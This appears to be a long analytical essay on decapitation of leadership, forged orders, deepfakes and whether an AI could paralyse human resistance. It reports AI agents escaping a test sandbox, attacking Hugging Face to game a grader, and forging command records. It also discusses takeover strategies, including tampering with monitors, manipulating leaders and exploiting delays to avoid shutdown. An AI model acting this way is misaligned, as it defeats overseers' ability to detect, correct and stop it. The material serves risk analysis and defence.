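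One of the few estimates of how quickly an organization must replace the people it loses concerns Mexican cartels, though it covers members rather than leaders. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that the cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022 and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. That means replacing roughly a tenth of their members each year. The paper's model also implies that locking up more members would increase both homicides and the size of the cartels.

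### Breaking a network

In the first two models, leaders are people who hold posts. Another approach is to study who communicates with whom and work out how many people an attacker must remove before the rest can no longer reach each other.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tested a computer-generated network of 10,000 members and 20,000 links, in which most members had only a few links and a small number of hubs had a great many. Removing 5 percent of the members at random did not lengthen the average path between those who remained, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. The network broke into small pieces after losing about 18 percent of its members, starting with the biggest hubs. When they removed hubs the same way from a real map of the internet from the time, it broke at about 3 percent.

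Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out the threshold for random losses. A randomly connected network falls apart when the share of members removed reaches

p_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

where κ is the average of the squared number of links per member, divided by the average number of links. Squaring gives hubs a very large weight. If links are spread at random and members have four on average, κ is 5 and the network survives until it has lost 75 percent of its members. In a network of a million members with a typical pattern of hubs, κ is about 100, so random losses would have to reach about 99 percent.

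Fewer people have to be removed when hubs are targeted, because removing a hub also removes many of the links that others relied on. For a very large network with the same pattern of hubs, the method in Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001), *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, gives a threshold of about 5.6 percent. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, objected that this method uses a smooth approximation and mishandles members with only one link. Their exact version gives about 2 percent. In a network of 10,000 people, the thresholds would be about 560 and 200 people. Because a small change in the mathematics makes that much difference, the model is unlikely to give a reliable number for a real government.

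The attacker also has to know who the hubs are. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* finds that the threshold is about 7 percent if the attacker knows all of them, but about 25 percent if it has a one-in-five chance of knowing each of the best-connected members. According to Lambiotte (2025), data on covert groups are often incomplete and unreliable.

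Some networks have few hubs to remove. da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, studied a child-abuse ring on the dark web that Brazilian police raided between 2014 and 2016. Police would have had to remove about 60 percent of the core users to break up the core completely. The actual arrests damaged the network about as much as random losses would have.

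### Networks that repair themselves

The calculations so far leave out what the survivors do next. In 2014 Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot tried to include it, using police intelligence and arrest records on cannabis growers in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2012 (summarized in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption*, 2016). They simulated five strategies. Two removed the people with the most influential positions, two removed those with the most valuable skills (such as rigging a building's electricity supply), and one removed people at random. They combined these with three rules for how the survivors might find new partners.

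None of the five strategies broke the network, and some made it more efficient. The growers had probably been working inefficiently because nothing had forced them to improve. The researchers still saw a case for persistent pressure, because a more efficient network is also more visible to the police, who can then identify the replacements. They also found that recently formed networks were easier to disrupt.

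A later Dutch study, *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), reached a similar result using police data from 2006 to 2023 and a model in which people weigh the profits of working together against the risk. Arresting those who connected otherwise separate people reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), the network often reorganizes into smaller, more specialized groups that the police find harder to see.

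Both studies simulate the removals, so they show what could happen under the researchers' rules. They also measure success by whether the trade continues. Small groups can grow cannabis without a national plan, but a resistance that survived only as small groups might have lost the ability to act together. On the other hand, officials who lose their usual contacts can look up a colleague in a directory and call him, whereas a drug trafficker who calls strangers risks prison.

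### What history can measure

The attacker's chance of success against one person is the easiest to estimate. In Johnston's data, governments succeeded in 39 percent of attempts on insurgent leaders. In Jones and Olken's data, assassins succeeded in 20 percent of attempts on national leaders. If an attacker had an independent 39 percent chance of removing each of five successors, the chance of removing all five would be just under 1 percent. The opening strikes on Iran in 2026 suggest that a modern air force with good intelligence can do far better, but the published lists name only the people who died, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

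Replacement times are also fairly well known, and range from hours in Poland to more than three months in Burundi. But too few states have lost everyone with the authority to appoint successors for an average of those cases to be useful.

The probability of a common cause, a single event that removes many leaders at once, probably matters most, and it is the hardest to estimate from history. Smolensk and Khamenei's last meeting prove that such events happen, but not how often to expect them. Governments also change their rules after a disaster, as Poland did, which removes one common cause but doesn't help us find those that no one has noticed. A government can learn more about how quickly it would replace its leaders by running exercises in which the first ten people on the succession list can't be reached.

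## Could forged orders do what killing leaders cannot?

An attacker who impersonates a general can send his army to the wrong place or tell it to surrender, while one who kills him still has to face his successor. Impersonation also hides the loss of a leader, so no deputy steps in and no succession plan starts. Units that would have fought on without orders may stop because they think they have been ordered to, and disciplined troops may obey fastest.

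A single credible denial, from the leader or anyone else his subordinates trust, can discredit a forged order. The attacker therefore needs the order to take effect before anyone contradicts it, or has to silence the people who could. Killing the leader removes the person best able to deny the order, so killing and forgery may work better together than either does alone.

### Berlin, July 20, 1944

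Shortly after 12:40 p.m. on July 20, 1944, a bomb exploded under a table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. It killed four people but only slightly injured Hitler. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who had left it there in his briefcase, flew back to Berlin believing Hitler was dead.

His fellow plotters meant to take over Germany with Valkyrie, an existing emergency plan for using the army's reserve troops against unrest at home. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes the messages they had prepared. The first announced Hitler's death, claimed that party leaders who had never served at the front were trying to seize power, and gave the army control of the state. Soldiers who arrested Nazi officials would think they were stopping a coup.

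Much about these orders was genuine. General Friedrich Olbricht, who issued them, was a senior officer of the reserve army, and they went out over the army's own teleprinters. A subordinate who checked their source would have found little wrong. But the orders falsely claimed that Hitler was dead, and Olbricht lacked the authority to start Valkyrie. His superior, General Friedrich Fromm, had that authority but refused to take part, so the plotters arrested him and carried on.

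News that Hitler had survived spread faster than the plotters' orders. According to the timetable in the German Federal Ministry of Defence's *The Bendlerblock* (2017), Olbricht waited until about 4 p.m. because he wasn't certain that Hitler was dead. Fromm then telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at headquarters and learned that Hitler was alive. At about the same time, headquarters sent counter-orders to the military districts, and from 5 p.m. radio stations reported that Hitler had only minor injuries. The message announcing his death was still going out to its twenty addresses at 9 p.m., perhaps partly because Lieutenant Röhrig, who handled the teleprinter traffic, had become suspicious and was delaying it.

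Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, obeyed the plotters at first. By 6:30 p.m. his troops had sealed off the government district. But one of his officers had doubts and asked permission to check the news with Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Around 7 p.m. Remer went to see Goebbels, who put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer, who had received a medal from Hitler eight months earlier, recognized his voice. Hitler ordered him to crush the uprising. Soon after midnight a firing squad shot Stauffenberg and three other plotters.

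Officers far from Berlin believed the false report of Hitler's death for longer. In Paris, German troops arrested the leaders of the SS and its security service that evening, and in Vienna and Prague they detained Nazi officials. The troops released their prisoners when their commanders accepted that Hitler was alive.

Remer changed his mind when he recognized Hitler's voice on a telephone line that Goebbels provided. In 1944 this was good evidence, because very few people could have imitated Hitler well enough to fool an officer who had met him. If the bomb had killed Hitler, nobody could have arranged such a call. Jander thinks Hitler's death would also have freed soldiers from their personal oath to him and brought several undecided generals over to the plot.

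### Orders in a dead man's name

On the night of August 14, 1945, a group of Japanese officers used both killing and forgery to try to stop the broadcast of Emperor Hirohito's recorded speech accepting surrender. When Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, who commanded the division guarding the palace, would not join them, they killed him and put his seal on a forged order. His troops obeyed it, cut off the palace and spent hours searching for the recording. Around dawn, General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in eastern Japan, went to the palace and told them the order was false. They withdrew, and the speech was broadcast at noon.

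Although Mori could not deny the order, Tanaka still could. To keep the deception going, the officers would have had to kill or isolate Tanaka too, along with anyone else the troops would have believed, and a large organization usually has many such people.

The Taliban kept up a much longer deception. Their founder, Mullah Mohammad Omar, died in April 2013, and the few leaders who knew went on issuing statements in his name for more than two years. A July 2015 statement endorsed peace talks with the Afghan government. Later that month, the government announced his death and the Taliban confirmed it.

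Omar had been in hiding since 2001, so his followers didn't expect to see or hear him. The statements also came from the people who had always passed on his messages, an advantage an outside attacker would lack. Some commanders broke away when they learned the truth, but most stayed, and the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz two months later.

### Fake calls and videos since 2022

On March 16, 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the website of the television station Ukraine 24. They posted a video in which a computer-generated Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and put a similar message in the station's live news ticker. The head didn't fit the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky quickly posted a video rejecting it. A few viewers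 may have briefly believed it, but there are no reports of any unit surrendering.

A more realistic fake would probably have failed as well. Zelensky had publicly refused to leave Kyiv, so a sudden surrender would have surprised his soldiers, and he was free to deny it. If Russian troops had killed him or cut him off in February, Ukrainians would have had more trouble disproving the video.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior American officials, often to other officials. One impersonator that year contacted senators, governors and business executives, posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers, and the impersonator asked one for a list of people the president could pardon. At least some believed the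 messages were real until the requests became odd.

In June someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio with a fake account on the messaging app Signal, contacting three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The State Department alerted its diplomats about two weeks later, and officials said the attempt had failed. The FBI later dated the wider campaign back to 2023, so it lasted about two years, though each deception seems to have been brief.

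These impersonators apparently wanted information, access or money. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) discusses a case that was closer to a forged order. Just before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters there received calls in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Journalists exposed the calls within about a day, and Biden won easily.

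The most costly fake call targeted the engineering firm Arup. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected fraud but joined a video call, where he saw fake versions of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (roughly 25 million US dollars). The deception lasted about a week, until he checked with the head office.

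Arup's employee could carry out the instructions alone, and the supposed need for secrecy gave him a reason not to check with anyone. A surrender requires thousands of people to act, and some of them will question the order. An attacker who wants to deceive a state may therefore do best with orders that only one or two people have to obey.

### Iran's unseen leader

Since March 2026, Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has had no easy way to prove that his orders are genuine, though they may well be. In October he was still communicating only in writing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mojtaba Khamenei is healthy, attended father’s funeral', says Iranian diplomat*.

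Other people have supplied the missing pictures of Mojtaba Khamenei. On April 5 an account on X posted a 45-second video of him entering a military operations room with an Israeli nuclear site on the screen. IBTimes UK's *The Truth About the 'Viral' Mojtaba Khamenei Nuclear Video* reported that it had drawn 2.6 million views and that X had labeled it AI-generated. The Tribune's *Is Iranian supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei really in a war room?* also judged it a likely fake. They are probably right, but the checking was weaker than it appeared. The analysis in Hindustan Times' *Fact check* came from Grok, X's chatbot, and IBTimes UK then relied on Hindustan Times. Better evidence is that Iranian state media never carried the video, though they had good reason to show such a scene.

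Iranian media have added to the confusion. A photograph of Khamenei that they circulated in July was made or processed with Google's AI tools, according to CBC's *Fact check* (2026). On August 8 the Mehr news agency released a short clip of him talking to a group of men, without saying when or where it was filmed, Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) reported. Akça (2026), in *Mücteba Hamaney’in görüntüleri diye servis edilmişti gerçek ise kısa sürede ortaya çıktı*, wrote that the recording was from before March 2026 and showed a religious class. The clip was apparently real, but it wasn't evidence that he was alive in August.

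In November, media linked to the Revolutionary Guards released footage of what they said was the meeting that chose Khamenei. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, noticed that three senior clerics barely moved and asked whether AI had generated the video. Their stillness is weak evidence, and Azarmehr writes for the Middle East Forum, which is hostile to the Iranian government. But July's photograph had made the suspicion easier to believe.

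Even Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has given conflicting accounts of his access to Khamenei. On July 21 he said their contacts were "increasing day by day", but in early August he called communication "very difficult", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. Sakshi Post's *Iran’s Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei “Fully Healthy” and Running the Country* reports that officials say Khamenei joins meetings by audio conference. No independent source has confirmed his condition, and appearing in public to settle the matter could get him killed.

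The state still carries out orders in Khamenei's name, presumably because officials receive them from people they know. This gives great power to whoever controls how the orders are passed on. If Khamenei became unable to rule, a small circle could keep issuing decrees for him, as the Taliban's leaders did for Omar. So far, relaying his decisions has slowed the government without splitting it. A dispute between two factions that each had a letter from him would be much more dangerous.

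### When people stop believing real evidence

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that teaching people about deepfakes (realistic AI-made audio or video) may also make them doubt legitimate material. In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting fake ones.

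Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the dividend in *The Liar's Dividend*, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants either read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video of it. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but did little among those who had watched the video. The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were harder to make, so false denials may now work better against video. Voters judging a politician also risk much less than officers deciding whether to obey an order.

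President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018, and when he gave a televised address at New Year, his opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, junior officers seized the state radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) says the deepfake accusation "helped facilitate a coup", but loyal troops ended the attempt within hours. Later forensic tests found no sign that the video was fake.

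Such doubts weaken both a leader's denial and a forged order. A general loss of trust therefore does little for an attacker who wants an army to do something specific, but it could help a lot if the attacker only wants the army to hesitate, because commanders who believe neither message may wait for a third. Officers trained in mission command would be less likely to wait, since they could keep working toward the last aim they had confirmed.

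If a copied voice isn't enough, an AI attacker might persuade someone to skip a check. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But unlike a donor, who is free to give at any time, an officer may have to see a valid code before acting, however convincing the caller is.

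### What it costs to check an order

How much a check is worth depends on how often a forgery would pass it. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an order is genuine = odds before the check × (chance a genuine order passes ÷ chance a forged order passes)

Suppose an officer who receives an order to surrender initially thinks it equally likely to be genuine or forged. If a genuine leader always sounds right and only one forger in a hundred does, recognizing the voice makes the order 99 percent likely to be genuine. If 80 percent of forgers can copy the voice, the figure falls to 56 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Now suppose the officer asks for a code that a forger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing and a genuine leader gives correctly 95 percent of the time. A correct code makes the odds 9,500 to 1, but the officer will also reject one genuine order in twenty. (All these figures are invented.)

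Codes are the fastest strong check against forged orders. The American president carries a card of nuclear codes, and missile crews compare a code in a launch order with one they keep locked in a safe, which takes minutes at most. Most of the work comes earlier, because someone has to distribute the codes securely and replace them regularly. Hugh Shelton, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff around 2000, wrote that President Bill Clinton's codes had gone missing for months without the Pentagon knowing.

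In a call-back, the person who receives an order contacts the sender through a number or line he already has. Fromm did this in 1944 and had his answer almost at once. This works well if the sender is alive and reachable, but otherwise the recipient may wait indefinitely. Delays also add up across levels of command. If five levels each spend ten minutes calling back, the order arrives fifty minutes late. That rarely matters when a government is ending a war, but a nuclear attack could be over by then.

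People who know each other can also use private knowledge to check a caller's identity. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This check is quick, but a captain could not use it on an order from a minister he has never met.

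Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out an order alone. Two officers in an American missile crew must both find a launch order valid and then act together. The rule adds little time but requires more staff, and one person's refusal can stop a lawful order. It protects better against a rogue officer than against a good forgery, which could fool both people for the same reason. The second person is more useful if he has a separate source of information.

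Couriers are the slowest way to confirm an order. After Hirohito's broadcast in August 1945, Japan's government worried that commanders overseas would not believe or obey it. It sent three imperial princes to armies in Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia to confirm that the emperor really wanted them to surrender. The journeys took days, but the commanders could hardly dismiss the emperor's relatives as an enemy trick.

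Governments can check an order more strictly when obeying a false one would do more harm. A false order to stay alert for another night does little harm, so a radio message may be enough. An order to surrender or launch a missile is hard to undo, which justifies a longer delay to verify it. But very strict checks can also lead people to reject genuine orders. Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese lieutenant on Lubang, distrusted leaflets so much that even genuine ones didn't persuade him to surrender.

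## What would be different if an AI attempted it worldwide?

Most attackers in the historical cases had one country, army or group to defeat. An AI trying to paralyze resistance everywhere would face nearly two hundred governments, along with companies and armed forces that don't answer to one another. It might also have advantages no human attacker has had, such as the ability to run thousands of copies of itself.

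Removing leaders would mainly be useful to an AI of intermediate strength, one that could reach many leaders but would probably lose to people who were still organized. It wouldn't need to remove leaders if it could defeat every army, and it would have to try something else if it couldn't get near them.

### Finding leaders in many countries

Computers already help people hunt for leaders. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, a reprinted Financial Times investigation, describes how Israel tracked Ali Khamenei before killing him in February 2026. Israeli intelligence had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used algorithms to study the habits of senior officials' guards and drivers. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that two anonymous sources also told the Associated Press about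 the hacking.

This kind of work would probably be easier for an AI than for a human agency. Israel had already automated much of the tracking that analysts used to do by hand, and software that works in one capital can run in others. Scientific American also cites security researchers who say cameras all over the world have similar weaknesses.

But the cameras were one of hundreds of sources of information. Israel's prime minister had told the Mossad to make Iran its priority in 2001, so the attack drew on more than twenty years of work, including the recruitment of agents. The Americans also had a human source, whose information about Khamenei's meeting was more concrete than anything from the cameras. An AI might recruit informants online, and the evidence on AI persuasion suggests some people would agree. But no AI is publicly known to have recruited someone close to a head of government.

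Khamenei also made himself easier to find by not living in hiding. That morning he was not in either of his two bunkers, which Israel's bombs could not have reached. An AI planning a worldwide attack would need similar opportunities in many countries on the same day.

Even then, the AI would only have found its targets. Israel also had fighter jets, precision weapons and American help to kill them. An AI would have to control weapons near each target or persuade people to fire them, and it can't copy an aircraft the way it copies software. Its reach would help it much more with watching leaders than with killing them. Isolating or impersonating a leader takes less equipment, so those forms of decapitation seem more plausible.

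### Acting everywhere at once

An attacker who strikes every target at the same time gives none of them a chance to hide first. People find this hard to organize in secret because each additional plotter may talk or change sides. It may be easier for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with many steps.

The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Some of its agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a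 message board that one of them had set up. Between July 8 and July 13 the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents had the narrow aim of tricking the program that graded their test, because some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results because the information would help the rest.

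The agents also changed plans quickly. Early on July 11, one of them found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds stopped their other work and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. A human conspiracy could hardly recruit hundreds of people in a day without someone reporting it.

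Fast, large-scale coordination would help an attacker, but this incident was very different from a simultaneous attack on states. Everything the agents did was digital, and an agent can switch targets in seconds, while a weapon has to travel. The agents also duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict. By July 13 they still had no general way to fool the grading program, and Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much of the coordination helped them.

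OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards for the test. In its later experiments, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made a model less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test, with a reduction of at least 100-fold in the best case. This result is reassuring only about models that stay inside such products.

The agents had leaders of their own. The board's founder had designated a successor, who became one of the board's main organizers. On July 12 the activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. This looks like an accidental decapitation, but many ordinary agents disappeared at the same time and the attack had produced little of use to them, so it is impossible to say how much losing the coordinators contributed. An AI could probably replace its coordinators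 easily, since another copy of the same model has the same skills and can read the same messages.

### What a short gap could be worth

Human attackers usually need a survivor who is willing to bargain and can give them what they want, as the United States needed Delcy Rodríguez in Venezuela. An AI might only need people to do nothing for a few hours or days while it copied itself onto computers they didn't control.

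A short gap in leadership could be the AI's biggest advantage. Poland in 2010 and Iran in 2026 both survived such gaps, but if engineers were waiting for permission to shut down an AI, a few hours could matter a great deal.

No direct evidence supports this advantage, and it depends on what the AI still controls after the attack. If people could still cut the power to its computers a week later, the attack would only have delayed them and shown them that the AI was hostile. The AI would also still need electricity, replacement chips and repairs. Until machines could provide all of these, it would have to keep millions of people working, which would require officials and managers whom those people still obeyed.

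An AI's aims could also strengthen resistance. Poles joined the underground partly because obedience offered them little protection from the Germans, and people who believed an AI meant to kill or permanently rule them would have a similar reason to fight. The AI would therefore have a strong incentive to hide its aims or offer some people a deal.

### Many governments instead of one

No single person or office commands humanity, so an AI that killed the leaders of a dozen countries would leave many others with working governments and armies, and the first deaths would warn them. The Americans and Israelis struck Khamenei's meeting when they did partly because they expected Iran's leaders to go into hiding once the war began.

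A warning doesn't guarantee safety, though. The Israeli army says it surprised Iran's leaders in February 2026 even though they had prepared heavily after the attack the previous June. Governments might also misread the warning. If several leaders died of apparently natural causes, or if each government blamed a familiar enemy, the survivors could start fighting one another.

Resistance spread across many governments would be hard to destroy but also hard to organize. Nobody can order every country to disconnect its data centers, so governments would have to agree to do it. They often fail to agree on much easier things, even when none of their leaders have been killed. An AI might do better to prevent that agreement than to attack the people negotiating it.

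Far fewer than two hundred governments may also matter. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced AI systems. If stopping a hostile AI depended mainly on what those companies and the two governments did in the first days, the leaders of most other countries would matter much less during that time. They would still matter in a long conflict, because they control territory, factories and troops that the AI would have to deal with.

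### Would an AI rather keep leaders in place?

A patient AI could gain more from influencing living leaders than from killing them. If it killed a president, his authority would pass to somebody else, but a president who trusted its advice would keep that authority and prevent anyone else from using it.

In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, imagines a path to takeover in which nobody needs to die early. In this scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to detect them, and then draw the company's newer and more capable models into the scheme. As people hand over more work, the agents gain control of the company and of future AI development. They could seize military power only later, when governments and armed forces depend on them. Killing an official early would be a mistake, because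 it might lead people to shut everything down.

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She presents this as a personal view, not a measurement. One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be a misleading term for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task. That may be true, but it's only partly comforting, since the agents recognized that breaking into another company's servers was outside their task and did it anyway.

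In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which leaders could be alive but powerless. AI systems would run factories and data centers, write most code, do much of the work of law enforcement and fight any wars, and other AI systems would do most of the checking. If they all turned against people together, a president could give the right orders and have them ignored. This would be a huge common-cause failure, and decapitation would add little to it. Christiano thought in early 2023 that people would probably be fine if every existing system built with the standard methods rebelled at once, but in his account the danger grows as people rely on such systems for more of their essential work.

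*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, argues that the main danger is the leaders themselves. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and would then no longer need the undecided officers who determine the outcome of most coups. The argument doesn't require a hostile AI, but Forethought adds that someone might unknowingly use deceptive systems that later seize power for themselves.

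A hostile AI would have good reason to protect such a leader for as long as he was useful. His sole control of the army would also make decapitation far more effective. Human soldiers may question a strange order or rally to a deputy, but a robot army built to obey one man might obey anyone who could impersonate him. A country with such an army would depend on one person, which is what made some militant groups fragile.

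Influencing leaders has drawbacks for an AI as well. Leaders leave office, quarrel with their advisers and sometimes change their minds, and a deception that lasts for years gives many people a chance to notice. Whether an AI would influence leaders or kill them probably depends on how much time it has. An AI that nobody suspects has little to gain from killing them, but the risk might matter less to it once people have discovered it and are about to shut it down.

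### The people who can switch it off

In an AI emergency, a company's security staff and engineers may matter more than the president of the company or the country. They are usually the first to see that something is wrong, and they know which systems to stop. The July incident shows in unusual detail how a few of them responded.

OpenAI's staff had several early chances to intervene. On May 26, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about another group of agents, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software service they were using to communicate. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for security incidents did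 not yet understand how important the messages between agents were.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 its staff found evidence that their own agents were probably responsible.

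OpenAI then moved much faster. That same day its staff ended the hacking tests, removed accounts the agents had created, and sharply restricted the research systems' internet access. By July 23 the company reported that it had shut down everything running on the model family most responsible, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version.

It took nine days from the start of the attack to trace the agents, even though nobody had killed, captured or cut off a single decision-maker. The delay came from failing to connect the warning signs. An attacker gains little by removing people who haven't noticed it, and might lose a lot, because a missing security chief would make his colleagues look harder. It would be safer for the attacker to interfere with the information these people rely on, and the agents had already begun to learn how. Wijk and colleagues found false records of commands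 in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. The examples they saw were small tests, and the agents meant to fool the grading program, but the same false records would mislead a human reader.

The investigation had a related weakness. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. There's no sign that it hid anything the other agents did. But if a hostile AI had run the attack, copies of that AI might have helped investigate it.

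Hugging Face's response is more encouraging, because its staff stopped the intrusion a week before anyone knew who was behind it, without waiting for OpenAI or the government. Technical authority is therefore less concentrated than it seems from inside one AI company, since the owners of the computers under attack can also act. But they can protect only their own systems, and in July only OpenAI could shut down the models.

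The United States announced in September 2026 that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel would probably not have shortened the July response, since the delay was within one American company and between that company and another. It would be more useful if agents running on American computers attacked a Chinese power company. Officials on each side would already know whom to call, and Beijing could ask what was happening before concluding that Washington had ordered an attack.

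That matters because blame is hard to assign in such a crisis. In 2025, RAND, an American research organization, ran exercises in which players acted as senior US officials facing deadly cyberattacks by AI agents that no one controlled. Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. A channel can help officials work this out only if companies have told their governments what they know and the people at each end can prove who they are. It also relies on a small group of officials, so it needs deputies and backup connections, like the rest of a government's emergency plans.

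### Where leaders fit in the arguments about AI takeover

The best-known arguments that an AI could defeat humanity include surprisingly little about leaders. An exception is a scenario in which Wasil and colleagues briefly mention machines that kill most human leaders.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. The computers needed to train a system with human-level abilities could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it, and those copies could earn money, do research and recruit human allies. He mentions political leaders and the heads of AI companies only as people whom AIs might threaten into cooperating. He makes a strong case that AIs could be numerous, but his argument is weaker for the period before they have weapons and a secure place to run, when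 organized people could still stop them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a far more intelligent AI would defeat humanity even though people can't predict how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. If they are right, a longer line of succession would hardly matter. But the comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A beginner who starts with several extra pieces has a better chance, and people would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI could acquire what it lacked by persuading or paying people. That may be true, but doing so would take time and leave evidence.

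RAND's 2025 report on extinction examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable quotes its conclusion that extinction would not be plausible unless someone intended it, and that even then "an actor would need to overcome significant constraints." Michael Vermeer, the report's first author, wrote in Scientific American that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He considered pandemics a plausible threat to the species, but noted that a disease killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

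Those survivors might eventually rebuild, but they would be scattered across the world without working states and would find it very hard to organize against an AI. Resistance could therefore end long before humanity did. RAND's findings are good evidence that extinction is hard to cause, but much weaker evidence that people could keep fighting together.

Killing leaders would also complete only one part of most paths to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain in which an AI causes real harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence. Decapitation would mainly affect people's ability to intervene, and perhaps their ability to recover. The paper also describes a slower path, in which leaders could keep their titles while people hand over so many decisions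 that they permanently lose the ability to take them back.

Skeptics doubt that AI systems would get this far. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a system's power depends on its access as well as its intelligence, and that people can limit access with familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions. The July incident supports this view only in part. Familiar methods failed to keep the agents from obtaining access that nobody had meant to give them, though others, such as revoking passwords and disconnecting machines, stopped the agents once people knew what was happening. The skeptics' case is stronger for AI systems that people can still disconnect than for those that hospitals, armies and power companies can't do without.

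### Making decapitation less useful to an AI

Governments can guard their leaders more closely, and they can also reduce what an attacker gains by removing them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If many AI systems start interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Against an AI that resists, he recommends a planned series of steps, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply.

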